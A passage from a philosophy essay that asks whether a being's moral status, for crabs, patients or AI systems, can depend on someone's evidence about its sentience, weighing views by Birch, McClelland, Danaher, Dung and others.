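Candidature depends on evidence by definition. Crabs could not have been candidates before anyone had studied animals like them, and they became candidates without changing in any way. Birch's account would be a clear example of the strong evidence-relative view if candidature were the same as moral status, but a being can have either without the other. A candidate may turn out to feel nothing, since the definition requires only a realistic possibility of sentience. And as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe, some of the investigation priorities may be just as sentient as the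 candidates but less studied. If spiders can suffer, sentientism implies that they have moral status now, before anyone does the research.

The requirement of rich evidence further separates being a sentience candidate from having moral status. If an organism were so alien that we had no idea what made it suffer, even though we were sure it did, we could not identify risks to its welfare or design precautions. It would therefore not be a sentience candidate, although on sentientism it would certainly have moral status. Birch also allows for moral status without sentience. He considers reasonable the view that all human life is sacred, sentient or not, and on that view an embryo may have moral status long before it is a sentience candidate.

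Sentience candidature bears on whether people act recklessly. Birch's first principle is that we ought to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. His second is that it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate, a question he would give to citizens' panels. Whether people are reckless depends on what they had reason to believe, and so on their evidence, but the suffering that makes recklessness matter does not depend on evidence.

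Among their criticisms of this scheme, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that "err on the side of caution" is empty until someone specifies which error to avoid. Weak evidence of pain may justify a ban on some kinds of fishing if we most want to avoid hurting fish, but if we most want to avoid restricting people's liberty, we should allow the fishing until the evidence is strong. Birch argues that denying the sentience of sentient beings tends to do terrible harm, while protecting insentient ones usually does less. His critics reply that nobody can compare the two errors without knowing how often each occurs and how bad it is, which depends on the disputed science. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* concludes that both errors could cause grave harm in the case of AI.

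Current accounts also treat the evidence as open to question. Birch gives weight to signs that an animal represents risks and opportunities as better or worse, as when hermit crabs weigh an electric shock against the quality of a shell. But a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, and presumably feels nothing. This seems a good reason not to treat such trade-offs as decisive. Birch treats each kind of evidence as one consideration among several, and thinks that even all of them together are enough only to make an animal a sentience candidate.

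These are disputes about how strong the evidence is and how much caution it justifies. If candidature were moral status, people could give crabs moral status just by becoming more cautious, since the definition of a candidate depends partly on what it would be "irresponsible to ignore". Birch's principles don't imply this, because they protect candidates in case they can suffer.

### When the probabilities are uncertain too

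To follow any of these proposals, a cook needs some idea of how likely it is that crabs feel pain. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) argues that we cannot get usable probabilities for AI. Precautions are supposed to begin once the chance of sentience passes some threshold. But researchers disagree about which markers indicate consciousness, how much weight each should have, and whether markers found in animals apply to machines at all. Any estimate will therefore have a large margin of error, and we may be unable to tell whether an AI system passes the threshold. McClelland doesn't expect research to fix this soon, because he thinks consciousness is deeply resistant to scientific inquiry.

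A large margin of error is not always a problem. In the earlier example, the cook ought to stun the crab before boiling it if the chance of pain is above 0.05. She can decide what to do if she knows only that the chance lies between 0.1 and 0.5, but not if it could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.5. McClelland's objection is therefore strongest where estimates range from nearly zero to quite high, as they arguably do for AI.

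One response is to avoid creating AI systems whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland rejects this too, because people also disagree about which systems those are. Some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, and others don't.

McClelland proposes asking about valence, the positive or negative character of a mental state, and leaving consciousness aside. Sharks appear to lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can conclude that they don't experience colour even if we don't know whether they are conscious. If an AI system has no states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious, it isn't sentient, whether or not it is conscious. He recommends that developers avoid creating systems with such states. He admits that these states are hard to find, partly because a language model may have learned to talk as if it had preferences, but he thinks ordinary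 research can make progress.

His test can rule out sentience but cannot establish it, since a system may have the relevant states and still not be conscious. It also gives the cook little help, because the hermit crabs' trade-offs already suggest that some of their states have something like valence, and it is still uncertain whether the crabs feel those states.

McClelland assumes sentientism throughout, so his objection is about whether we can know what to do. On that assumption, an AI system's status as a moral patient still depends on whether it is sentient, however unreliable our estimates are.

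### Danaher and Shevlin on equivalence

John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism" comes closest to making moral status depend on evidence. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher argues that it is "right and proper to afford" a robot significant moral status if it behaves roughly like an entity whose significant moral status people widely accept. "Afford" could mean recognising a status the robot already has or giving it one. If it means giving, the robot's status may depend on us.

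Danaher mostly makes our recognition of moral status, rather than the status itself, relative to evidence. He calls ethical behaviourism "a normative and epistemic thesis, not a metaphysical one". An ethical behaviourist can accept that sentience is the ultimate ground of our duties to animals and humans. She claims that consistent behaviour is enough to justify believing that a being is sentient, because we have no more direct access to anyone's experiences. Danaher counts brain activity as behaviour because we can observe it and because scientists learned which patterns go with pleasure by asking people what they felt.

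He illustrates this with a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see your friend running up and down the street the next day, you have good reason to think he was faking. But you learned this from more of his behaviour, without observing his pain or its absence. Here behaviour is plainly evidence of something else, as it must be if the friend could have been faking.

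Other passages suggest a stronger view. Danaher denies that what happens "on the inside" is ethically important, and writes that "performative artifice is always sufficient for grounding moral status". He also discusses philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like humans but have no conscious experiences. Even if moral status requires consciousness, he says, we should treat a zombie like any other human being.

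The verdict on the zombie fits the weaker view well enough. We would have every reason to believe that it was conscious, and so to treat it as a moral patient, but we would be wrong. Danaher adds that nobody could confirm that something was a zombie, because no evidence could outweigh its behaviour. That limits what we could find out about the zombie without giving it moral status.

Danaher says in a footnote that sentience could ground moral status only if it were knowable through some outward sign. This goes beyond a claim about evidence, because it excludes undetectable sentience as a ground. On this view, if a crab suffered in a way that could never show in its behaviour or its nerves, its suffering would not give it moral status. Another footnote says that ethical behaviourism tends to reduce ethical questions to epistemological ones about what we can know.

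The footnote's rule still differs from the strong evidence-relative view. It makes moral status depend on features that are detectable in some way, and a being has those features whether or not anyone is watching. A robot that would cry out when struck has that disposition before anyone strikes it. If a crab's suffering shows in its nerves, that suffering can ground the crab's status before any scientist looks. The rule therefore avoids the result that made the strong view seem to threaten realism, which was that publishing a study would raise the crab's status.

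In *What Matters for Moral Status*, Danaher himself later separates the question of which properties ground moral status from the questions of what counts as evidence of those properties and how to infer them from that evidence. He says ethical behaviourism is mainly about evidence and is not a theory of what grounds moral status. When Sven Nyholm objects that what a robot can feel is what ultimately matters, Danaher replies that an ethical behaviourist can agree.

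Jilles Smids argues in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* that ethical behaviourism cannot then be neutral about what grounds moral status, since anyone who infers moral status from behaviour must infer some property that matters to it. Wincing, for example, is evidence of moral status only if pain is relevant to it. Danaher concedes this, but answers that similar behaviour will be good evidence whichever mental property turns out to be the ground. That may be too optimistic, because a Kantian looks for autonomy, and a crab's wincing is no evidence of autonomy even if it winces exactly as a person would.

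In *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, Shevlin (2021) prefers to look at how a system works. Under his "cognitive equivalence strategy", we should consider an artificial system a moral patient to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with beings, such as animals, that we already consider moral patients. Danaher reports that these mechanisms might include episodic memory and an internal system for registering events as desirable or undesirable.

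Shevlin and Danaher disagree about the moral status of an imaginary sea slug that reacts to injury as a more complex animal would, but only through mechanisms in its skin. Shevlin thinks its lack of a sophisticated cognitive architecture counts against it. Danaher replies that this assumes architecture is better evidence than behaviour, and points to people with hydrocephalus who lack some typical brain structures but behave relatively normally. They disagree about which evidence to trust, and Shevlin presents his question as epistemological.

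### Dung's argument from grounds and criteria

Several of these proposals partly respond to what Leonard Dung calls the epistemic objection. The objection is that we need a criterion of moral status other than sentience, because we have to decide now how to treat animals and machines and can't reliably tell which of them are sentient. Dung also finds this reasoning in David Gunkel, who bases moral status on our relations with a being, and in Marian Dawkins, who thinks animal welfare science can measure health and satisfied preferences without addressing consciousness.

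*Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status is Flawed* (Dung 2022) argues that this reasoning confuses the ground of moral status with the criterion for it. Dung uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for any conscious experience, and considers only the kind of moral status that rests on psychological capacities.

1. Either sentience is what grounds moral status or it isn't.
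2. The difficulty of detecting sentience doesn't show that it isn't the ground.
3. Suppose, then, that sentience is the ground, and that someone proposes another feature, F, as the criterion.
4. If F reliably tracks sentience, F is useful because it indicates sentience, so we can detect sentience after all.
5. If F doesn't reliably track sentience, it doesn't reliably track moral status either, so it is no use as a criterion.
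6. So the difficulty of detecting sentience gives us no reason to adopt a criterion that is independent of sentience.

Dung supports step 2 with an analogy. Being H₂O makes something water, and being clear, tasteless and odourless helps us recognise it. Water would still be H₂O even if we could not test the chemical structure of most samples. Similarly, sentience could ground moral status even if we could never tell which beings were sentient. Dung accepts that moral status would then be unknowable too. He writes that the rational response would be "to despair", not to change the criterion.

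The argument works just as well if reliability comes in degrees, although steps 4 and 5 treat it as all or nothing. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that crabs are sentient, and F is some pattern of behaviour. If sentient animals are four times as likely to show F as insentient ones, then finding F in crabs raises the odds that they are sentient from 3:7 to 12:7, a chance of about 0.63. If sentient and insentient animals are equally likely to show F, the chance stays at 0.3. Given that sentience is the ground, finding F is evidence about crabs' moral status only to the extent that it is evidence about their sentience.

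Dung overstates his case when he says that we should use the ground as our criterion however grave the obstacles to detecting it. He defines a criterion as something we can use in practice to identify moral patients, and nobody can use an undetectable feature for that. His argument shows only that a criterion has to be an indicator of the ground. A simple rule might also be useful for other reasons. For example, a law that protects all crabs could save inspectors from telling species apart, even if only some species are sentient. But such a law would determine which animals to protect without determining which have moral status.

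### Is moral status a practical notion?

Someone might object to the analogy with water because moral status is a practical notion. On this view, we have the notion so that we know whom to take into account, and a status that nobody could ever detect would be useless for this. Legal adulthood would then be a better comparison. Lawmakers care about maturity, but it is hard to measure, so they use age, which officials can check. Reaching the age of majority makes someone a legal adult and is not merely a sign of legal adulthood, partly because age is easy to check. If moral status works like this, our ability to detect a feature can affect whether that feature is the ground of moral status.

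Against this opponent, step 2 of Dung's argument seems to beg the question. Dung says it is "perfectly coherent" that we might never know the facts about moral status. He also says we find the ground of moral status by thought experiment, comparing cases that differ only in whether a being is conscious. The opponent denies that we can set aside what people are able to know. The later steps don't beg the question, because they only say what follows if sentience is the ground.

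But her comparison with adulthood doesn't establish premise 1. A forged birth certificate may give officials excellent evidence that a sixteen-year-old is an adult, but it doesn't make him one. Legal adulthood depends on age, not on evidence of age, even though people chose age because it is easy to check. A practical notion of moral status could likewise rest on some detectable feature of crabs, whether or not anyone had detected it.

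She also could not use premise 1 to argue for constructivism. Ease of checking helps determine what legal adulthood is because people made the notion for their own purposes. To say that moral status is similar is to assume that people make it too, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Her worry about guidance has an easier solution. Dung recommends a precautionary principle for deciding which beings to consider, and then weighing each being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. If there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI system is sentient, its suffering should count half as much as that of a being we are sure is sentient. Like the cook, people can then know what they ought to do without knowing which beings have moral status.

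The table shows what each proposal makes relative to evidence.

| Proposal | Ground of status | Criterion | Our duties | Status itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebo: expected value | No | Left open | Yes | No |
| Sebo and Long: non-negligible chance | No | Left open | Yes | No |
| Birch: sentience candidates | No | Yes, markers of sentience | Yes | No |
| McClelland: valence | No | Yes, but only to rule sentience out | Yes | No |
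| Danaher: behavioural equivalence | Only in a footnote, which requires the ground to be detectable | Yes, behaviour | Yes | No |
| Shevlin: cognitive equivalence | Left open | Yes, cognitive mechanisms | By implication | No |
| Dung: indicators of sentience | No | Yes, indicators of sentience | Yes | No |

None of the seven makes moral status itself depend on evidence.

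## Whether status itself can depend on evidence

Anyone who thinks that evidence determines a being's moral status, and not only how we should treat it, has to specify whose evidence counts and when.

X has moral status to degree d for agent A at time t if and only if A's evidence at t gives a probability p that X is sentient, and d = f(p).

Here f rises with p. The simplest choice is f(p) = p, where 0 means no moral status and 1 means the status a crab would have if it were certain to be sentient. A crab then has a status of 0.3 for a cook whose evidence gives a 0.3 chance that it feels pain. Sebo's expected value principle also multiplies by 0.3, but only to find how much weight the cook should give the crab, whereas on the strong evidence-relative view, 0.3 is how much the crab matters.

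### The case for the view

Mary Anne Warren called moral status "a tool" for specifying which beings we have obligations to and roughly what those obligations are. Delon (2015) develops this idea in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, writing that moral status is less a reflection of what things are like than a constraint on how agents respond to them, and that it stands in for all our obligations towards its bearer. He adds that agents should at least be able to know why a being has its status. Agents could not use a status that rested on something undetectable to decide how to act.

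A defender of the strong view can turn this into an argument.

1. A being's moral status is the bundle of obligations that agents have towards it.
2. What an agent ought to do depends on her evidence.
3. So a being's moral status depends on the agent's evidence.

Premise 2 is the prospectivism that Zimmerman defends with the case of Jill and the three drugs. In *Perspectivism and Rights*, Bruno (2025) supports a similar view on the grounds that an innocuous act can't be wrong if we have no way of knowing that it will cause serious harm through some fluke.

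Premise 1 is much weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status warns against inferring a being's status from how wrong it is to harm it or how strong our reasons are to help it. For instance, a father's special reasons not to kill his own child don't give that child a higher status than a stranger's. Similarly, a cook who reads a new study can acquire a duty to stun crabs without any change in what crabs are owed for their own sake.

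Delon's position does little to support the strong view. He thinks agents should be able to know that a pig is sentient, has a complex emotional life and enjoys play, and these are facts about the pig. He also quotes Elizabeth Harman's definition of moral status, which doesn't mention anyone's evidence. On her definition, a thing has moral status if and only if harms to it matter morally. A harm matters in this sense if there is a reason not to cause it simply because it is bad for that thing.

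The defender could drop premise 1 and propose the strong view as the account of moral status that would be most useful to agents. She would then have to show that we can accept its implications for particular cases.

### Four cases

In the first case, a new study raises the probability that the crab feels pain from 0.3 to 0.8. On the strong view, the crab matters much more morally once the cook has read the study, at least for her, although nothing has happened to the crab.

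It would be odd if publishing a study could change a crab's moral status, but that doesn't settle whether status can depend on evidence. Delon argues that facts outside an animal can affect its moral status, such as its vulnerability or its dependence on a person who rescued it. If he is right, a being's status can change while its own capacities stay the same. But vulnerability and dependence plausibly affect how well or badly an animal's life can go, whereas publishing a study does not make boiling any worse for the crab.

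The first case also has an awkward consequence for moral history. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, describes the widening of moral concern as the gradual correction of two kinds of error by philosophers: errors about which features matter, such as the view that only rational agents had moral standing, and errors about which beings have those features, such as the view that only vertebrates could be sentient. A defender of the strong view can still count the first kind as an error about moral status. But if the evidence of the time made sentience in invertebrates very unlikely, she must hold that invertebrates had very little status for people then, and that later research increased it.

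In the second case, a cook and a diner look at the same crab. The cook has only her old textbook, which gives a 0.005 chance that the crab feels pain. The diner studies crustaceans and puts the chance at 0.8. The crab then has a status of 0.005 for the cook and 0.8 for the diner. These statuses don't contradict each other, just as a town can be near for one traveller and far for another. But if the diner tells the cook that crabs matter more than she thinks, they seem to disagree, even though on the strong view each may be right about the crab's status for herself.

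Moral status should also give reasons to everyone, including the intelligent Martian of the encyclopedia entry. A Martian who had never heard of crabs might have evidence that made their sentience very unlikely. On the strong view, crabs would then have almost no moral status for him. Bruno reports a related problem for prospectivism, the view that duties depend on the agent's evidence. It seems incompatible with universal claim rights, which a being has against everyone. Prospectivists can reduce this problem by holding that the being at least has the same moral status for everyone, but the strong view rules this out.

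In the third case, a man kicks what looks, sounds and smells like a sleeping dog but is actually a mechanical prop from a film set. His evidence makes it 99 per cent likely that he is kicking a sentient animal, so on the strong view the prop has nearly all the moral status of a dog. He certainly acts wrongly in the evidence-relative sense, but there is no one in the prop for him to wrong.

People can have duties concerning things that lack moral status, and these duties don't give the things a claim on anyone. *What is sentience?* points out that you may have a duty not to destroy someone's car, but that this duty comes from the owner's interests, not from any interest of the car's. The man's duty not to kick the prop is more unusual, because it comes from the risk that a dog is there.

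The fourth case is the reverse of the third. A hypothetical patient with locked-in syndrome is awake but cannot move. Every test her doctors can perform indicates that she is unconscious, so on their evidence there is only a 0.01 chance that she can feel anything. A surgeon operates on her without anaesthetic. On the strong view, she has a status of 0.01 for the surgeon during the operation. If his evidence had ruled out sentience, she would have had no status for him. She has full status for herself, because her own evidence that she is sentient could hardly be better.

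Real tests can reduce this kind of error. Shepherd's *The moral status of conscious subjects* describes the Perturbational Complexity Index, which measures how the brain responds to a disturbance such as a magnetic pulse. It can distinguish between unresponsive, minimally conscious and locked-in patients better than chance. If such a test showed the surgeon that his patient had been awake, he would think he had discovered that he had hurt someone who mattered. The strong view implies that she hardly mattered for him at the time and that the test made her matter from then on.

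The defender might accept the first two results as surprising but harmless. The last two are much harder to accept, because they give moral status to a prop and take it away from a person in agony.

### Wronging someone by risking harm

The defender may reply that we can wrong a being without hurting it. A duty is "directed" if we owe it to someone in particular. As the philosopher Katz explains, someone who drives erratically and injures you has wronged you, which gives you a special standing to resent him and demand an apology. If he can also wrong you by driving dangerously but missing you, perhaps the man on the film set can wrong the prop.

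Philosophers have discussed at length whether such "pure" risks, which never lead to harm and which their targets never notice, are wrongs or harms. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines that Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam. She means to kill him and reasonably believes that the gun holds one bullet, but it holds a blank. From her point of view, there is a one in six chance that she will shoot him when she pulls the trigger, but he is in no danger. Beth still wrongs Adam, but Rowe argues that the risk doesn't harm him, because it exists only in her mind and so cannot set back his interests.

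Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, also separates the wrong from the harm. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and one person faces a 0.5 chance of it while another faces a 0.25 chance. If each risk were a harm equal to the expected harm, and both people received the shock, the first would suffer 150 units in total and the second 125. But they seem to have suffered equally. Bowen concludes that risk is rarely or never a harm, though we still owe it to people not to expose them to risk.

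Others disagree about harm. Placani argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that intentionally imposing a risk on someone without her consent can both wrong and harm her, and Stefánsson defends the same conclusion about harm against Rowe in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*. But the claim about wronging does not depend on this dispute. Adar and Perry (2023) argue in *Negligence Without Harm* that tort law should let people sue over unreasonable risks that never materialise, because exposing someone to such a risk wrongs that person whatever happens next.

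We can therefore plausibly wrong someone by risking a harm that does not occur, but it doesn't follow that we can wrong something that turns out not to be a subject. If a mannequin were on the bench in Adam's place, and Beth had every reason to think it was a man, she would be just as reckless and just as much to blame. But she would not wrong the mannequin on either of two accounts that Rowe mentions. On one, wronging someone means violating that person's right, and on the other, it means failing to treat him as someone to whom one owes a justification. A mannequin has no rights, and nobody owes it a justification. The interest theory of rights gives the same result. As Bowen states it elsewhere, a being has a right only if its wellbeing is important enough to place someone else under a duty, and a mannequin has no wellbeing.

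Beth may be uncertain whether her act will hurt the person in front of her, or whether there is a person in front of her at all. The literature on pure risk is mostly about the first kind of uncertainty. The cook's uncertainty about the crab is of the second kind, so the fact that Beth can wrong Adam with a blank doesn't show that the cook can wrong an unfeeling crab.

In *'I didn't know it was you'*, Lewinsohn (2024) finds a rule in the common law of negligence under which an agent's evidence about a risk gives her a duty, but she owes it to all and only the people who are actually in the danger zone. He imagines that someone does something today that creates an unreasonable risk for anyone who is in a certain building at noon tomorrow. All her evidence suggests that Hector will be in the building and Bertha will be across town, but in fact Bertha is in the building and Hector is not. Lewinsohn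 argues that, under this rule, the agent has wronged Bertha but not Hector.

Lewinsohn does not discuss sentience, but the rule extends naturally to the crab. The cook's evidence gives her a duty to take precautions, and she owes them to the crab only if it is in fact sentient. His account also explains why the relevant property would be sentience rather than being a crab. If a basketball court will be dangerous at noon and the members of some club are likely to be there, the danger zone is the court, not the club. Like belonging to the club, being a crab matters here only as evidence of another property, in this case sentience.

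He doubts that interests can explain why Bertha has a complaint that Hector lacks, since the agent's act may affect both in the same way. That problem doesn't arise for crabs, because if sentientism is true, a crab that suffers has interests and an unfeeling one has none.

The surgeon's case is more difficult, because he has been careful and has no evidence that his patient can feel anything. A similar problem arose in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A guard pushed a passenger onto a moving train and dislodged a package that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing far away on the platform. Judge Cardozo held that the guard had not wronged her, because he could not have foreseen any danger to her. But Nico Cornell thinks the railroad's employees wronged her without violating her rights, according to *Are Wrongs Always Right Violations?*,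 Jotwell's review of his 2025 book. In *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, Slavny (2025) also denies that someone must be at fault in relation to a person to wrong her.

If Cardozo was right, the surgeon may not have wronged his patient either. But this doesn't support the strong view, because Palsgraf had full moral status throughout, and Cardozo's ruling was about what the guard owed her given what he could foresee. Bruno, who thinks an act can't be wrong if its harm was unforeseeable, adds that the act may still be highly regrettable and that others may be permitted to stop it. A nurse who knew the patient was awake could stop the surgeon for the patient's sake, whatever the surgeon's evidence.

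### The dependence objection

A deeper problem is that the strong view seems to rely on the kind of ground for moral status that it was meant to replace. The p in the definition is the probability that X is sentient. The cook's evidence also gives some probability that the crab's left claw is larger than its right, but nobody thinks the crab's moral status rises with that probability. The obvious explanation is that sentience matters morally and claw size does not. But if sentience matters, a sentient crab already has what matters before anyone collects evidence about it, and the evidence matters because it bears on whether the crab is sentient.

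Dung's argument about grounds and criteria has a similar structure, as do some accounts of risk. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, argue that what makes an act wrong is closely connected to what makes it wrong to risk that act. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, goes further and argues that the general moral fact that an act is wrong grounds the wrongness of risking it, when risking it is wrong. For example, it is wrong to risk killing Adam with a gun because killing is wrong, even if the gun doesn't fire. Similarly, a chance that a crab can suffer calls for caution because suffering matters.

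The defender could insist that a being's moral status comes from its probability of sentience, not from sentience itself, and that nothing further explains this. This is consistent, but it leaves the shape of f unexplained. We would have no reason to expect status to rise with the probability of sentience rather than fall, or to be greatest when sentience is certain. It also gives the cook a strange reason for stunning the crab. She would be doing it because of the state of her evidence, when surely she should do it because the crab might otherwise be in agony.

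The trouble becomes clearer if the cook can change her evidence. In the earlier example, stunning every crab meant a loss of 5 per crab, and a perfect test for pain would have cut her average loss to 1.5. Now suppose she could instead take a pill that made her forget the research, so that on her remaining evidence the chance that a crab feels pain was 0.001. If the 100 units of harm from boiling a crab that feels pain count in proportion to the crab's status for her at the time, the loss from boiling would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 per crab, which would make the pill better than the test.

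The defender will answer that the cook should judge the pill by the evidence she has before taking it. On that evidence, taking the pill and then boiling the crab has an expected harm of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she shouldn't do it. This answer is right, but the reason is that the pill would not affect the crab's capacity for pain. The cook's present evidence is relevant to what happens after she forgets it only because it is evidence about something that her forgetting would not change.

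The objection doesn't rule out every role for evidence. Someone could hold that a being has moral status only if it is sentient and we also have evidence that it is. The film prop would have no status, because it isn't sentient. But the locked-in patient would still lose her status when her doctors had misleading evidence, and it is unclear why somebody else should have to know about her pain before it can matter.

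### Status in two senses

The defender could give up some ground and distinguish two senses of "status", as Parfit distinguishes senses of "wrong". In the fact-relative sense, the crab has moral status if it is sentient. In the evidence-relative sense, its status is what the agent should expect its fact-relative status to be. If a sentient crab has a status of 1 and an unfeeling one has a status of 0, the crab's evidence-relative status is

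p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The strong view gives the same number when f(p) = p, and now we can see where it comes from. The distinction also removes the problems in the four cases. A study can raise a crab's evidence-relative status without changing its fact-relative status, and the cook and the diner can give different figures without either being confused. The prop had high evidence-relative status and no fact-relative status, and the patient had the opposite.

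We can use "status" in both senses if we keep them apart. But the second sense depends on the first, because we can't say what status someone should expect a crab to have unless a crab can have status in a sense that doesn't depend on her expectations. So the defender keeps the strong view's formula but gives up its claim that evidence fixes moral status at the most basic level.

### Status as a public standing

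A more ambitious reply treats moral status as something like a legal standing that a community grants beings once the evidence meets an agreed requirement. Shepherd describes an early proposal of Birch's that could serve as a model. Under its rule about evidence, statistically significant results showing one credible sign of sentience in one species are sufficient evidence for the whole order that species belongs to. Under its rule about action, the community should then protect those animals without further weighing costs and benefits.

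This handles some of the cases well. Everyone in the community relies on the same public evidence, so the crab has the same status for the cook and the diner. The film prop doesn't belong to any order of animals, so it has no status. But crabs would still gain status when a study was published, and animals that suffered without showing any credible indicator would still have no status.

A precautionary rule protects crabs for their own sake, in case they can suffer. So the point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes about Kant doesn't apply here, since it is that sparing a crab for the sake of people doesn't give it moral status.

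The main difficulty is that a community can set the wrong requirement. Critics can ask, for example, whether Birch's rule for deciding which animals to protect by law leaves out some that suffer. If animals mattered because they met the requirement, it could never leave out an animal that mattered. Public standing is a useful institution, but we need a prior idea of moral status to judge whether it protects the right beings.

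The defender might appeal to Lewinsohn, who thinks that social practices ultimately determine who counts as a victim of a wrong. But this concerns who may demand an apology or compensation, not who matters. Hector has as much moral status as Bertha, even though he has no complaint about the building. And in the practice Lewinsohn describes, who counts as a victim depends on where people actually were, not on where the evidence suggested they were.

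### Ideal evidence

The last reply is that moral status depends on ideal evidence, the evidence that a perfect inquirer would have. Publishing a study would then not change a crab's status, since the perfect inquirer would already have taken the result into account. A cook's or a surgeon's ignorance would not affect moral status either. Whether this is still an evidence-relative view depends on how much the perfect inquirer can find out.

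If the inquirer can find out everything, including whether the crab feels pain, p will be 1 for every sentient being and 0 for everything else. The strong view will then assign moral status to exactly the same beings as sentientism does. Probability and evidence add nothing to the view in this case, because she is certain that the crab feels pain only because it does.

The literature on risk contains the same collapse. Bowen discusses John Oberdiek's remark that from an "omniscient perspective" risk "just disappears", since someone who knows everything knows whether the harm will occur. Bowen suggests a way to preserve some risk. Suppose a man has an allergy that causes a reaction half the time he eats cherries. He could know all about the allergy before eating a slice of cherry pie and still not know whether this slice will make him ill. If determinism is true, someone who knew every fact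 beforehand might be able to work out the outcome, so Bowen suggests assuming only that the man is reasonably well informed.

Bowen's distinction between knowledge before and after the event doesn't help with the crab, because whether the crab can feel pain doesn't depend on a future event. A perfect inquirer could remain uncertain only because, as noted earlier, a crab's behaviour and nerves may not settle what it feels.

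Suppose she is limited, so that her probability stays at 0.6 however long she investigates. The view is then no longer equivalent to sentientism, because it gives the crab a status of 0.6 whether or not it suffers. If the crab suffers, that status is too low, and if it feels nothing, the view gives moral status to something that nobody can wrong. So wherever limited ideal evidence differs from sentientism, it repeats the mistakes about the patient and the prop.

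Either version also loses the strong view's main attraction, that moral status should guide agents. The cook does not have ideal evidence and may never have it, so she has to estimate what a perfect inquirer would conclude, using the same studies of shocks and shells that she would use to estimate whether the crab feels pain. She can then be uncertain or mistaken about the crab's moral status, just as she could if it depended on the facts.

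## When dependence on minds makes morality mind-dependent

Suppose the strong evidence-relative view is true, despite its serious problems. The crab's moral status for the cook is then 0.3, because that is the chance, on her evidence, that it feels pain. That makes premise 1 of the original argument true. If premise 2 is also true and evidence depends on minds, the crab's status depends on minds. Whether this threatens realism depends on premise 4, the claim that realism about moral status is false if moral status depends on minds.

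Sentientism gives a quick reason to doubt premise 4. Sentientists base a crab's status on its capacity to suffer, which is a mental state. If every kind of dependence on minds were incompatible with realism, sentientism would be incompatible with realism too, whether or not status depends on evidence. But both realists and constructivists can hold sentientism, because it is a view about which beings matter.

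### The utilitarian puzzle

The philosopher Justin Morton raises the same puzzle about utilitarians, who think acts are right or wrong because of the happiness and unhappiness they cause. On their view, rightness depends on facts about minds. Yet a utilitarian can be a realist, and utilitarianism doesn't settle whether she should be. So constructivists must mean something more specific when they claim morality depends on minds.

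Two obvious refinements don't solve the puzzle. The first is to exclude merely causal dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* gives Gideon Rosen's example of fox terriers, which exist because of what breeders intended, though facts about them are objective. The second is to require that the mental facts don't themselves depend on moral facts. If wrongness depended on people's desires, but their desires depended on which desires were good, wrongness would ultimately depend on moral facts. Utilitarians still seem to make morality mind-dependent, because happiness doesn't merely cause an act to be right, and how happy someone is doesn't depend on any moral fact.

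Morton adds that a good definition must allow everyday moral explanations, for example that an act of infidelity was wrong because it hurt someone deeply. Realists and constructivists both need to be able to accept such explanations.

### Which mental states, and whose

Perhaps a moral fact is mind-dependent only if it depends on certain mental states. Desires and value judgements might count, for example, but not happiness. Morton objects that this makes utilitarians realists or anti-realists by definition, depending on whether happiness counts, when their theory should leave that question open.

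He also thinks that any such list needs a rationale. Someone could make a list fit every case that seems mind-dependent by writing down the mental state involved in each, but we still wouldn't know why those states matter. It is hard to see why "it's wrong because I think it's wrong" should be a controversial metaethical claim if "it's wrong because I want it to be wrong" is not.

Whether the crab's evidence-relative status is mind-dependent would depend on which mental states are on the list. It would not be mind-dependent if the list included only desires and value judgements, because the cook's evidence is neither. It would be if the list also included beliefs and the cook's evidence consisted of her beliefs.

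Another possibility is that morality is mind-dependent when an agent's own mental states determine what she ought to do or what matters for her. This is more promising for the argument from evidence to constructivism, because it separates the strong view from sentientism. On sentientism, the crab's status depends on the crab's mind, while on the strong view it depends on the mind of the cook, who is the one deciding what to do.

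Morton's counterexamples are duties to oneself. You have a duty not to shoot yourself in the foot, because it would hurt you, but this is no reason to give up realism. And if only one being in the world could be happy or unhappy, utilitarians, realist or not, would have to trace all her duties to her own mental states. There are also counterexamples in the other direction. If an act is wrong for someone because her culture condemns it, its wrongness is surely mind-dependent, even though it doesn't depend on her own mind.

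One of Morton's everyday explanations, that we ought to believe something because the evidence favours it, is an even closer parallel to the crab. If the cook has a forecast of rain, she ought to expect rain, though a better forecast may change that. Her neighbour, who has seen only the better forecast, ought to expect something else all along. What the cook ought to believe depends on her evidence, just as the crab's status does on the strong view. Nobody takes this to show that people constructed the principle that we should believe what our evidence supports. A philosopher who thinks epistemic norms are human constructions needs some other argument.

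One could reply that the two cases differ because a belief is someone's attempt to get the world right, so it is natural to assess it by her evidence, while a crab isn't anyone's attempt at anything. This seems correct, but it is a reason to doubt that moral status depends on evidence. It does not show that people would create moral status if it did depend on evidence.

### Whether minds explain everything

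A third idea is that a moral fact is mind-dependent only if mental facts explain it completely. On this view, a realist is someone who thinks the explanation needs something more. For a realist sentientist, that would presumably be the principle that any being that can suffer has moral status. The crab's capacity to suffer and this principle, which is not a mental fact, would together explain the crab's status.

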